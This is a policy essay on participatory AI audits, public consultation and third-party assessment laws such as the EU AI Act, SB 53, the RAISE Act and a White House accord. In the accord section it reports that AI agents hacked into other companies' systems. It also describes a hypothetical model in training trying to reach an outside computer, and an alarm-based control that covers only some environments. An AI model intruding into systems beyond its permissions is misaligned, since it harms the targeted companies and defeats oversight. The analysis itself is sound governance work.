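*AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, describes a fairly thorough form of consultation. The project team assesses a system's effects on stakeholders while formulating the problem, again after testing the model, and repeatedly after launch. Early on, the team asks whether its definition of the outcome to be predicted is fair and widely acceptable. At the bank, this would give borrowers who repaid by skipping meals a chance to challenge the choice to predict default. But the team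 decides whom to consult and how, and it writes the answers.

People's answers also depend on the options they know about. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most didn't know what else was available, and might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible. If the bank asked applicants it had refused whether they wanted clearer letters, most would probably say yes, although they might much rather have a loan officer read their file.

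A citizens' jury gives people more time and information. An organiser typically draws a dozen or more members of the public by lot, and they question witnesses over several days before agreeing on recommendations. The bank could ask a jury whether it should automate refusals at all. Few jurors drawn by lot would ever have been refused a loan, so the bank might also want a panel of people who had. Amsterdam's Participation Council was a panel of affected people. Juries and panels usually give advice that the organisation can reject, which puts them on the placation rung.

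A panel can also do some of the checking. In *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), researchers held three workshops, with four, nine and eight people. After a short introduction to auditing, each group checked whether TikTok's help pages met the DSA's rule on recommender systems, which requires a plain explanation and a way to change what the system shows. Members of the public are good judges of whether an explanation is plain, but the participants couldn't tell from the help pages whether the settings worked as TikTok described.

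### Audits with drivers, and public red teaming

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-year audit of Uber's pay in the UK, which the researchers conducted with drivers and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. The audit used data that 258 drivers obtained from Uber under data protection law, which lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. The data covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Because it came from Uber's own systems, the researchers could see much more than outside auditors usually can.

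Drivers helped choose what to measure. At one session, 15 of them discussed draft graphs of pay per hour, which depends heavily on which hours count. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger, while a British employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting. A driver who earned £120 in ten hours logged in, six of them on jobs, would make £20 an hour by Uber's definition and £12 by the tribunal's. The audit reported both measures.

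Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25 percent. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, under which the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary separately. Over the following year Uber's median share rose, and on some trips Uber took 50 percent. Passengers paid more, but drivers' average hourly pay fell, even by Uber's definition, and they spent more time waiting. A few drivers did better.

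Drivers who give their data to a campaigning group may not be typical, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effects of the new pricing from those of other changes, such as more drivers on the road. When the media reported that Uber was taking as much as 47 percent, the company replied that it did not take that much over a whole week and that its share had been stable for years. The audit did not oblige Uber to change anything.

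Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) planned *FairFare* from the start so that someone with power would use the results. They worked with a Colorado drivers' union whose transparency bill had failed in 2023. Some organisers blamed the failure on the platforms' lobbyists, who could quote internal data that the union didn't have. The union was interested in measuring misleading bonus offers, but drivers would have had to screenshot each offer within 15 to 30 seconds, often at the wheel. An organiser suggested measuring the platforms' share of fares instead. Over 18 months, 45 drivers supplied data on more than 76,000 trips. Organisers later said *FairFare* had influenced the wording and passage of a state transparency law, Senate Bill 24-75.

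Public red teaming needs much less organisation. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites evidence that everyday users can find harms that audits overlook. Companies can also offer "bias bounties", which reward people for reporting biased behaviour. Participants usually see only outputs, and they get involved after the company has decided what the system is for.

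### The proposal for decision subject representatives

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has involved patients in overseeing drug companies for about three decades. This practice began after people with AIDS demanded that officials take their experience into account. The FDA's Patient Representative Program recruits and trains patients to advise on matters such as clinical trial design and the balance of a drug's risks and benefits.

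The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an advisory role for people subject to AI decisions about jobs, housing or credit, similar to the one patients have at the FDA. These decision subjects would advise on which metrics or benchmarks matter most, as patients advise on which outcomes a trial should measure. They would also advise on what companies disclose, as patients do on drug labels.

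Agencies would find representatives through community organisations. For hiring software, they might go to job centres and libraries to recruit people who had looked for work through such systems. For education technology, they might recruit students, parents and teachers, particularly from poorer districts. Representatives would learn how the agency works and how to avoid feeling intimidated by academic and industry experts. They could join as "special government employees". The draft law asks agencies to look for people with little or no financial interest in the vendors.

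The proposal has three parts:

1. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, would consult representatives on a system's risks, on tests before it awards a contract, and on monitoring afterwards. Vendors might then use the same practices in their commercial products.
2. NIST would involve them in drafting technical standards for particular uses, such as hiring. Its first two drafts, on testing and on documentation, apply to all AI and suit this kind of involvement less well.
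3. Congress would add a representative programme to any new law on these systems.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, patient representatives are often active in online patient communities and pass on other people's experiences as well as their own. This is its reply to the objection that a few people can't represent everyone affected. The FDA has only a few hundred of these representatives, but it also runs cheaper programmes that reach more patients.

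Representatives might also have little influence. Under the draft law, agencies must "solicit the views" of decision subjects, but they don't have to follow those views or reply to them. That is placation on Arnstein's ladder, though an agency could go further and give representatives votes. The proposal does call for an evaluation of the representatives' impact on final decisions. It also defines a decision subject as the person to whom a decision applies, which would include a loan applicant but not her children.

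### The Participation Ledger

Even when a developer acts on a complaint, the next version of the model may bring the problem back. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "Participation Ledger", a machine-readable record that links what people said to what developers changed, and to a test of whether the change worked. His example is a public consultation in which residents use AI-generated images of a planned public space:

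1. Residents complain that the images leave out continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. The ledger stores the prompt they used and their reasons, along with the terms of consent and payment.
2. Developers fix the problem and link the fix to the complaint.
3. They write a test, consisting of a set of prompts and a rubric for scoring the images.
4. They rerun the test on every new version of the system.
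5. If a later version fails, an authorised community representative can issue a "capability voucher" to pause image generation until the developers have fixed it and repeated the test.
6. When the test catches a fault, the people who contributed to it earn credits, which the organisation using the system can convert into pay.

The bank could use the same method to check its refusal letters for condescension. It would rerun the applicants' rubric whenever its language model changed, and the debt-advice charity could hold the voucher.

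A voucher works only where an organisation has agreed to honour it, for instance in a purchasing contract or its own rules for releasing software. Otherwise, it is just a well-documented request. The ledger also suits some complaints much better than others. Developers can test for missing wheelchair paths, but they can't test a resident's objection to the city using AI images at all.

Nobody has yet used the ledger in a real deployment. Mushkani checked that his data format could hold representative entries, and examined the public documents of four participatory projects in urban AI. Three explained how they recruited people and one set out payment terms, but none fully linked contributions to specific changes. He acknowledges that organisations could use a ledger to track critics, and that people might submit poor contributions to earn credits.

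### Power to refuse in Oakland and Detroit

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, October 2026) analyses 22 documents on public-sector AI in Oakland, Detroit and Allegheny County to examine what happens when a law gives the public a say before a system is introduced.

In Oakland, California, the city council must approve any new surveillance technology before a department acquires it. A Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers reviews the proposal first. The council must consider the commission's recommendation but can overrule it. The council may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil rights are safe, which puts the burden of proof on the department.

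The commission has also struggled to get information because it has no full-time staff. A 2021 lawsuit claimed that the police and the City Attorney's office broke the ordinance by not handing over documents the commission had requested.

Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or council approval. By 2020, opponents were testifying at repeated hearings. Tawana Petty, an organiser, told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. The council still voted to extend the contract. In 2021, after years of campaigning, the council passed an ordinance requiring a hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. The ordinance makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

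Pandey and Saxena identify four things that set Oakland apart. The power to refuse existed in law before any consultation began, an outside body did the reviewing, the department had to justify its plans, and it had to report every year. All four seem sensible, but one partial success among three cases can't show which of them matter most.

### What 131 participatory projects have in common

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) collects 131 participatory AI projects from around the world. The most common types were community-led projects (39), co-design (26) and participatory governance (22). Only six were public consultations, six were participatory audits and three were co-governance. People took part in formulating the problem in 85 projects, in governance in 72 and in evaluation in 57, but in training models in only 16. Since far more projects included people in evaluation than were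 participatory audits, people seem to help with evaluation mostly as part of a wider project.

Pandey and Saxena cite a survey of more than 80 papers in which most projects only consulted people, so tokenism looks more common there than in these figures. Much of the difference probably comes from how researchers chose the projects. Mushkani included only those with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so his collection is weak evidence about the average AI project that claims to be participatory. He searched mainly in English and German, and half of the projects are in North America or Europe.

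### Allegheny County's child-welfare tool

When someone reports possible child maltreatment to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores the family's risk. The score helps staff decide whether to investigate.

The county described its process as a model of responsible AI governance, and it did much to earn that description. It held a competitive tender, commissioned an ethical review, and obtained separate evaluations of the process and the impact. In its 2019 FAQ, the county wrote that community engagement "has been a priority for the County throughout the project" and reported six meetings about the tool, three of them at an early stage. Advocacy groups, service providers and a family court judge were among the stakeholders.

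Pandey and Saxena's own list of documents dates the tender to 2014, the tool's launch to August 2016, the process evaluation to 2018 and the impact evaluation to 2019. Neither report could have influenced the decision to launch, although Pandey and Saxena describe all this as a four-year process that came before deployment.

Families whose records the tool uses do not appear as participants in any of the documents. Affected families had told researchers that a tool using signs of poverty to predict maltreatment treats being poor as evidence of being a bad parent. No official document records anyone raising, considering or rejecting this basic objection. The process evaluation does record a discussion of whether the tool would collect new data about families, in which presenters explained that it used only data the county already had.

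The ethical review found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate predictive tool. This addresses accuracy, but a parent could accept that the tool predicts well and still think it wrong to count her poverty against her.

The later evaluations covered racial disparities as well as accuracy. An independent study found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity between the rates at which reports about Black and white children led to investigation. Staff reduced the disparity to 9 percent by making their own assessments of the families.

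Documents can't show everything that people said at six meetings, and an advocacy group may well have raised the objection aloud. The study is also weaker on Allegheny than on Detroit and Oakland. Its documents include one by a community group for each of those two places but none for Allegheny, so the evidence of what families thought comes from a separate 2019 research paper. Rhema Vaithianathan co-wrote that paper and was lead author of the county's report on developing the tool. At least one of the developers therefore knew about the objection, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for its absence from the county's 2024 evaluation.

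Pandey and Saxena call this pattern the "legibility trap". An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it decides what to record before anyone speaks. A form with boxes for attendance, data security and accuracy has no place for the objection "do not build this". They argue that better record-keeping alone will produce more detailed records that still leave out the same objections, which would be a serious problem for the Participation Ledger. However, they do want agencies to publish dissenting testimony and demands not to deploy a system.

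### The power test

In Allegheny, the officials who commissioned the evaluations had also chosen the tool's goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, warn that an audit of this kind can make a political choice look like a technical one. They want every important audit to answer four further questions:

- **Who defined the problem?** The bank would have to name whoever chose to predict default, list the alternatives and say what would happen without a model.
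- **Who controls the system?** If a vendor owned the model, the bank would have to show that it could switch to another one without losing essential data.
- **Who benefits, and who bears the errors?** The bank saves loan officers' time, but a wrongly refused applicant may spend several afternoons appealing.
- **Who can contest a decision?** An auditor would check that applicants can reach a person with the authority to change the result.

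Organisations could add these questions to their existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews, so the test wouldn't need a new regulator.

Ragnedda and Ruiu's main example is the hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of medical need. They think their first question would have made it impossible to treat this as a minor modelling choice. That seems too optimistic, because predicting cost was common across the industry and a busy auditor might have accepted it.

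Their more radical demand is that affected communities have standing to influence a system's goals before deployment. Without that standing, an auditor in Allegheny could correctly report that officials had set the goal, and families would still have no way to change it.

### Arguments for and against participation

Affected people's knowledge can improve a whole programme as well as a single measure. Arnstein gives an example from Denver, where planners thought poor residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents pointed out that those shops also gave credit and cashed pay cheques. The two sides agreed to replace the education programme with new credit institutions. Even consultation, a low rung on Arnstein's ladder, can therefore change a plan if officials listen. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), based on design workshops with educators in Hawai'i,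 similarly finds that local context affects which AI outputs people consider concerning.

Participation can also make a system more legitimate. But an agency can hold a meeting, change nothing, and still truthfully say that it consulted the community. Such token consultation may be worse than none, because it makes an unpopular system look as if people had agreed to it.

#### Who volunteers

Participants may also be unrepresentative of the people affected. *Queering the Audits* (2026) reports a workshop in which 16 people looked for harms to queer communities in four types of AI system. All 16 came from a single conference and had technical backgrounds, and they worked in groups that each had 30 minutes for analysis. The paper acknowledges that people without technical training might find different harms.

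An evaluator who wants to find faults can learn of a real one from a single person, however unusual that person is. But sixteen volunteers can't show how common the fault is, or whether most queer people would accept the system once the fault was fixed.

#### Technical knowledge

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) points out that technical knowledge, which most people lack, makes it easier to make informed judgements about AI. Practical help can make up for much of this lack of knowledge. *MonitrLLM* (2026) cites research in which community members without technical training led large audits once they had tools for forming hypotheses and collecting evidence. In the Uber audit, researchers wrote software that let the non-profit's staff convert dozens of disorganised files per driver into a readable form. Oakland's commissioners had legal authority but no staff to do this kind of work.

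#### Unpaid work and delay

Participation also takes people's time, often without pay. One woman told a researcher in the 1960s that "the surveyer gets $3 an hour, and my washing doesn't get done". *Power to the People?* (2022), which broadly favours participation, warns that organisations can exploit participants if they misunderstand the role of participation. Pay would help with the lost time, but less with the frustration of being ignored. After years of campaigning in Detroit, Petty said she was "beyond exhausted".

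Both driver projects took about two years, and many companies would have replaced the model under examination by then. But much of that time went on building trust and software that the next audit can draw on. Delay before a launch can also be worthwhile, since a few extra months in Allegheny would have left time to ask families what they thought.

### Evidence that participation changes or stops systems

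There is reasonable evidence that outside pressure can change AI systems and the rules for them. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* notes that vendors improved their face-analysis software after a public audit named them. The Colorado law resulted more directly from affected people's work, although the evidence for this comes from interviews that the tool's designers held with the campaigners. Calacci and colleagues do not show that the law has raised drivers' pay.

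There is much less evidence of affected people stopping a system. Amsterdam's council objected to the welfare model, but the city abandoned it only after the pilot failed. In Detroit, opponents lost the vote on the contract. Of the three American cases, Oakland's ordinance gives the public the best chance of stopping a system, but Pandey and Saxena don't report any technology that Oakland's council refused on the commission's advice.

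They say they would be proved wrong if good co-design had even once made a public agency answerable to a community over a deployed AI system without outside legal authority. They found no such case in the research they reviewed. Such cases would be easier to find if agencies published every demand not to deploy a system, along with their reply.

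## What laws and agreements require

A local law lets Oakland's council refuse a surveillance system. Few AI laws give anyone a similar power on behalf of the people affected. Most require a company to evaluate its own system, and some add an outside check on part of that work. The audits required by New York City's hiring law examine only outputs, and those required by the EU's Digital Services Act examine mostly procedure. The newer laws and agreements are harder to classify.

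### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its heaviest duties to a list of "high-risk" uses. These include hiring, welfare, education and credit scoring, so the duties would cover the bank's loan system. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it, and a bank that builds its own model is both.

As a provider, the bank has duties concerning both process and outputs. It needs a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data, record-keeping and accountability, though banks can meet most of this duty by following existing financial rules. It must look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and test the model against measures and thresholds set beforehand. It must also check its data for biases that could lead to discrimination.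 The model must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the bank must state in the instructions for use.

The Act doesn't say what level is appropriate. Suppose the bank decides that its model may wrongly mark up to 12 percent of reliable borrowers as likely defaulters. The model in the earlier example wrongly marked 5 percent of reliable city borrowers and 10 percent of reliable rural ones, so it meets that limit. The bank would still have to consider the gap between the two groups, but it would initially judge for itself whether the gap was acceptable.

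Before launch, the provider carries out a "conformity assessment", which it does alone for most uses on the list. It checks its quality management system against the Act, examines its own technical documents, and confirms that the design and monitoring plans match them. It then signs a declaration that the system complies. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. National authorities can inspect any high-risk system later, but the Act does not require an independent review of the bank's model before the bank uses it to score applicants.

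The Act deals with effects mainly through monitoring after launch and reports of serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or breaches of fundamental-rights law. Someone who is refused a loan and borrows elsewhere at a higher interest rate probably wouldn't appear in any incident report.

### Whether the bank has to ask applicants

The Act also requires some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. It therefore covers the bank but not an ordinary private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants.

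The bank would describe how and how often it will use the scores, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, and how staff will oversee the system. It would also explain what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The bank could complete this assessment, like other impact assessments, without measuring any effects.

The Act mentions involving affected people only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its binding articles. The recital says that deployers "could involve" representatives of groups likely to be affected, along with independent experts and civil society organisations. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties, so the bank could complete the assessment without consulting the debt-advice charity.

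The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, is slightly stronger. An organisation that plans high-risk processing of personal data must assess its impact and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives. Guidance from European data protection authorities adds that an organisation should record its reasons if it doesn't seek these views or goes against them, so a regulator can at least challenge bad reasons.

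The GDPR's requirement to consult people "where appropriate" still leaves a wide exception, and organisations may protect their commercial interests when they consult. The requirement also covers only people whose data the organisation processes, which would usually leave out an applicant's children.

Other rights under the AI Act apply later. A refused applicant can ask the bank to explain the system's role in the decision, and anyone can complain to a national authority. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. None of these rights gives people a say in what the evaluator measures.

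The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, the bank's only duty to consider asking applicants for their views comes from the GDPR.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and must reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

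The Act doesn't require an outside evaluator for these models. A voluntary code of practice calls for one, with exceptions, such as when a company has searched and can't find anyone qualified. Whether that exception applies depends partly on who counts as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about this question. The exception would also be harder to use if there were more evaluators. The think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to support a market for outside assessment through grants and competitions, and to consider building up government evaluators too.

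### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most capable models. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use any.

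In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) explain the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones may leave people unprotected. SB 53 therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose evidence and lets government bodies check their claims. The group accepts that California still needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. Its members are well informed, but not all are outsiders, since one now works at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives incident reports.

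They leave the state to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so it has a reason to write a vague one. For example, "We test for dangerous capabilities before release" is much easier to keep than a promise to spend at least two weeks on each of four named tests.

SB 53 also covers a narrow range of effects. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that slowly made thousands of teenagers lonelier would fall outside this definition. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state, but companies don't have to consult the public about their frameworks.

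New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. From January 2027, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that other high-stakes industries have already learned why they need independent checks. One of its examples is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting. This example supports strict rules on independence more than it supports outside audits in general, because Enron had an outside auditor.

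Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the laws in California and New York. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies independent third-party audits as the main difference. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Because SB 315 builds on the same kind of transparency law, the audits will probably start by checking whether a company followed what it had published. If they check nothing else, they will have the same weakness as the first DSA audits.

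#### California's proposals for independent assessors

Two California bills concern AI assessors. SB 813 began as a plan for voluntary testing panels. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), companies that prove they are meeting safety standards would get some legal immunity over possible harms. AB 1405, as introduced, would have set up a state register of AI auditors and let people report auditors' misconduct. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the sponsors said they were amending the bills to work together, with safety standards for independent assessments.

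The legal status of California's independent AI auditors in autumn 2026 is less clear. The headline of Belsky (2026) is *California creates independent AI auditors*, but according to the summary, California "is moving to create" oversight of AI in workplaces, and the measures are bills. It is safer not to count them as existing duties for companies.

The immunity in the original plan would matter a good deal to affected people. Suppose a certified hiring tool rejects a deaf applicant because it misreads her speech in a video interview. If certification protected the vendor in court, an assessment that never tested the tool with deaf people could leave her worse off than no assessment.

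#### A federal bill

A draft by two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would expand on the Illinois idea. According to IAPP, licensed "independent verification organizations" would audit large developers twice a year, and they, rather than the developers, would get a liability shield.

The US House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (July 2026) defines an assessment as a review of whether a company's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation are adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. An assessor could therefore fail a company that had fully followed a poor framework. The bill defines catastrophic risk using the same figures as California: harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

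Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that assessors should also examine the models with their own tools, and likens this to an independent crash test. Fathom is a non-profit that promotes such schemes and backed SB 813. Its comparison of rival plans shows they differ most on what happens after a bad result. The congressional plan would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a deployment. Anthropic's would let the government block or deter one, and OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role. Congress has passed none of these plans, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

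### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The administration was under pressure because OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that each company promised:

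1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the auditors' reports.

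The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said it was "a start".

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that in December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the first board committee review by the end of January. An auditor hired on 31 December may therefore wait a month for the standards, which will be the company's internal ones.

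#### What the auditors will examine

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The quoted text of the accord refers only to whether the controls work as intended.

Suppose a company has an alarm that goes off whenever a model in training tries to reach an outside computer. The auditor confirms that the alarm works every time and that staff respond within minutes, but only three of the company's ten training environments have the alarm. Under the accord's wording, the auditor could approve the control because it does what the company intended. Under the July bill, the auditor would have to judge whether the controls were adequate, and would therefore have to object to the seven environments without an alarm.

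The December promise of an auditor "to monitor model safety" could mean something broader, such as testing the models directly. But the accord doesn't specify whether the audit covers models that a company uses only internally, how much access the auditor gets, or whether any findings will be public. Either a three-week review at the lowest assurance level in *Frontier AI Auditing* or a year-long audit inside the company might satisfy the promise. Stan adds that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

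The accord's clause on external assessment also leaves "independent" undefined, so a company could hire an assessor that sells it other services. Desai sees a giant loophole in the accord. The accord gives affected people no role in any of the four layers.

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. That could lead to more detailed standards and make the audits easier to compare, though the companies would have a large say in the standards.

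### The case for leaving companies some freedom

Companies have good reason to resist a fixed list of tests, because their models change quickly and a useful test may become too easy within months. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants testing to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). He has proposed an American standards body modelled on the one that oversees stockbrokers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating a body to test advanced models before release.

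The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, argues that the right mix of outside assessments depends on the model, its setting and the developer's existing expertise. One assessor might use a different method to check the developer's safety conclusions. Another might design a test in a specialised field, such as biology, for a developer with no experts in it, or provide extra staff during a busy period.

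The weakness is that all of this counts as third-party assessment. An outside biologist who writes questions for a developer's own test does useful work but doesn't check any of the developer's claims. A company free to choose the mix could hire outsiders mostly for this kind of help and get very little scrutiny.

Supporters of voluntary schemes can fairly argue that an imperfect agreement now is better than a law that may never pass, since Congress has passed nothing so far. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions unanswered. But voluntary promises are weakest when a company most wants to break them, for example when an audit would delay a release and a rival is about to launch.

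The industry is also divided over mandatory testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) asks governments to require testing before the most advanced models are released, in addition to internal evaluation and qualified outside assessment, and to build on the industry's existing practices. A law can require an assessment while leaving evaluators free to update their methods, so wanting flexible tests is not by itself a reason to make them voluntary.

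### Conditions for useful outside assessment

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, argued in September 2026 that outside assessment will work only if it meets eight conditions. CDT warns that assessments may neglect harms, give companies undue protection, and miss the most important sources of risk. As an example of the last problem, it cites New York City's hiring law, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

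A good scheme would therefore need to have a wide enough scope, cover ordinary harms as well as catastrophes, and make it hard for a company to defend itself by pointing to a passing result. The American frontier measures do badly on ordinary harms because they concentrate on mass casualties, huge losses and hacking.

A law that requires an annual test can't ensure that the test is valid. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that good rules are not enough, because evaluators still find it very hard to build tests that measure what they are supposed to measure. It is also hard to predict how people will use a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

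The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks every frontier AI company to let independent evaluators work inside it. They would examine the company's models, its practices in training, deployment and oversight, and serious incidents of real-world harm. This scope covers process, outputs and at least some effects. No AI company could own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators would control their own reports and could say publicly where they disagreed with each other or with company staff.

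The letter also asks companies to include "differing viewpoints", meaning several evaluating organisations with deep technical expertise. That would help with a disputed test of cyberattack skills, but it wouldn't bring in people affected by AI, such as the sister of the man who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which could make them less dependent on the companies. The clearinghouse could also pay affected people for their time, if its founders chose to include them.

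| Instrument | Process or outcome? | Who evaluates? | Must affected people be heard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Both, but few effects | Usually the provider itself | No |
| EU AI Act: fundamental rights impact assessment (from December 2027 for listed uses) | Forecast of effects | The deployer | No, only encouraged |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Both | The provider, plus outsiders under a voluntary code | No |
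| GDPR impact assessment | Forecast of effects | The organisation using the data | Yes, "where appropriate" |
| California SB 53 | Mostly process, plus incidents | The developer, with checks by the state | No, but the public can report incidents |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (status unclear) | Depends on the standards | Independent assessors | No such duty reported |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Mostly process, plus incidents | The developer | No such duty reported |
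| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Probably process first | The developer and an independent auditor | No such duty reported |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Whether controls work as intended | Internal team and external auditor | No |
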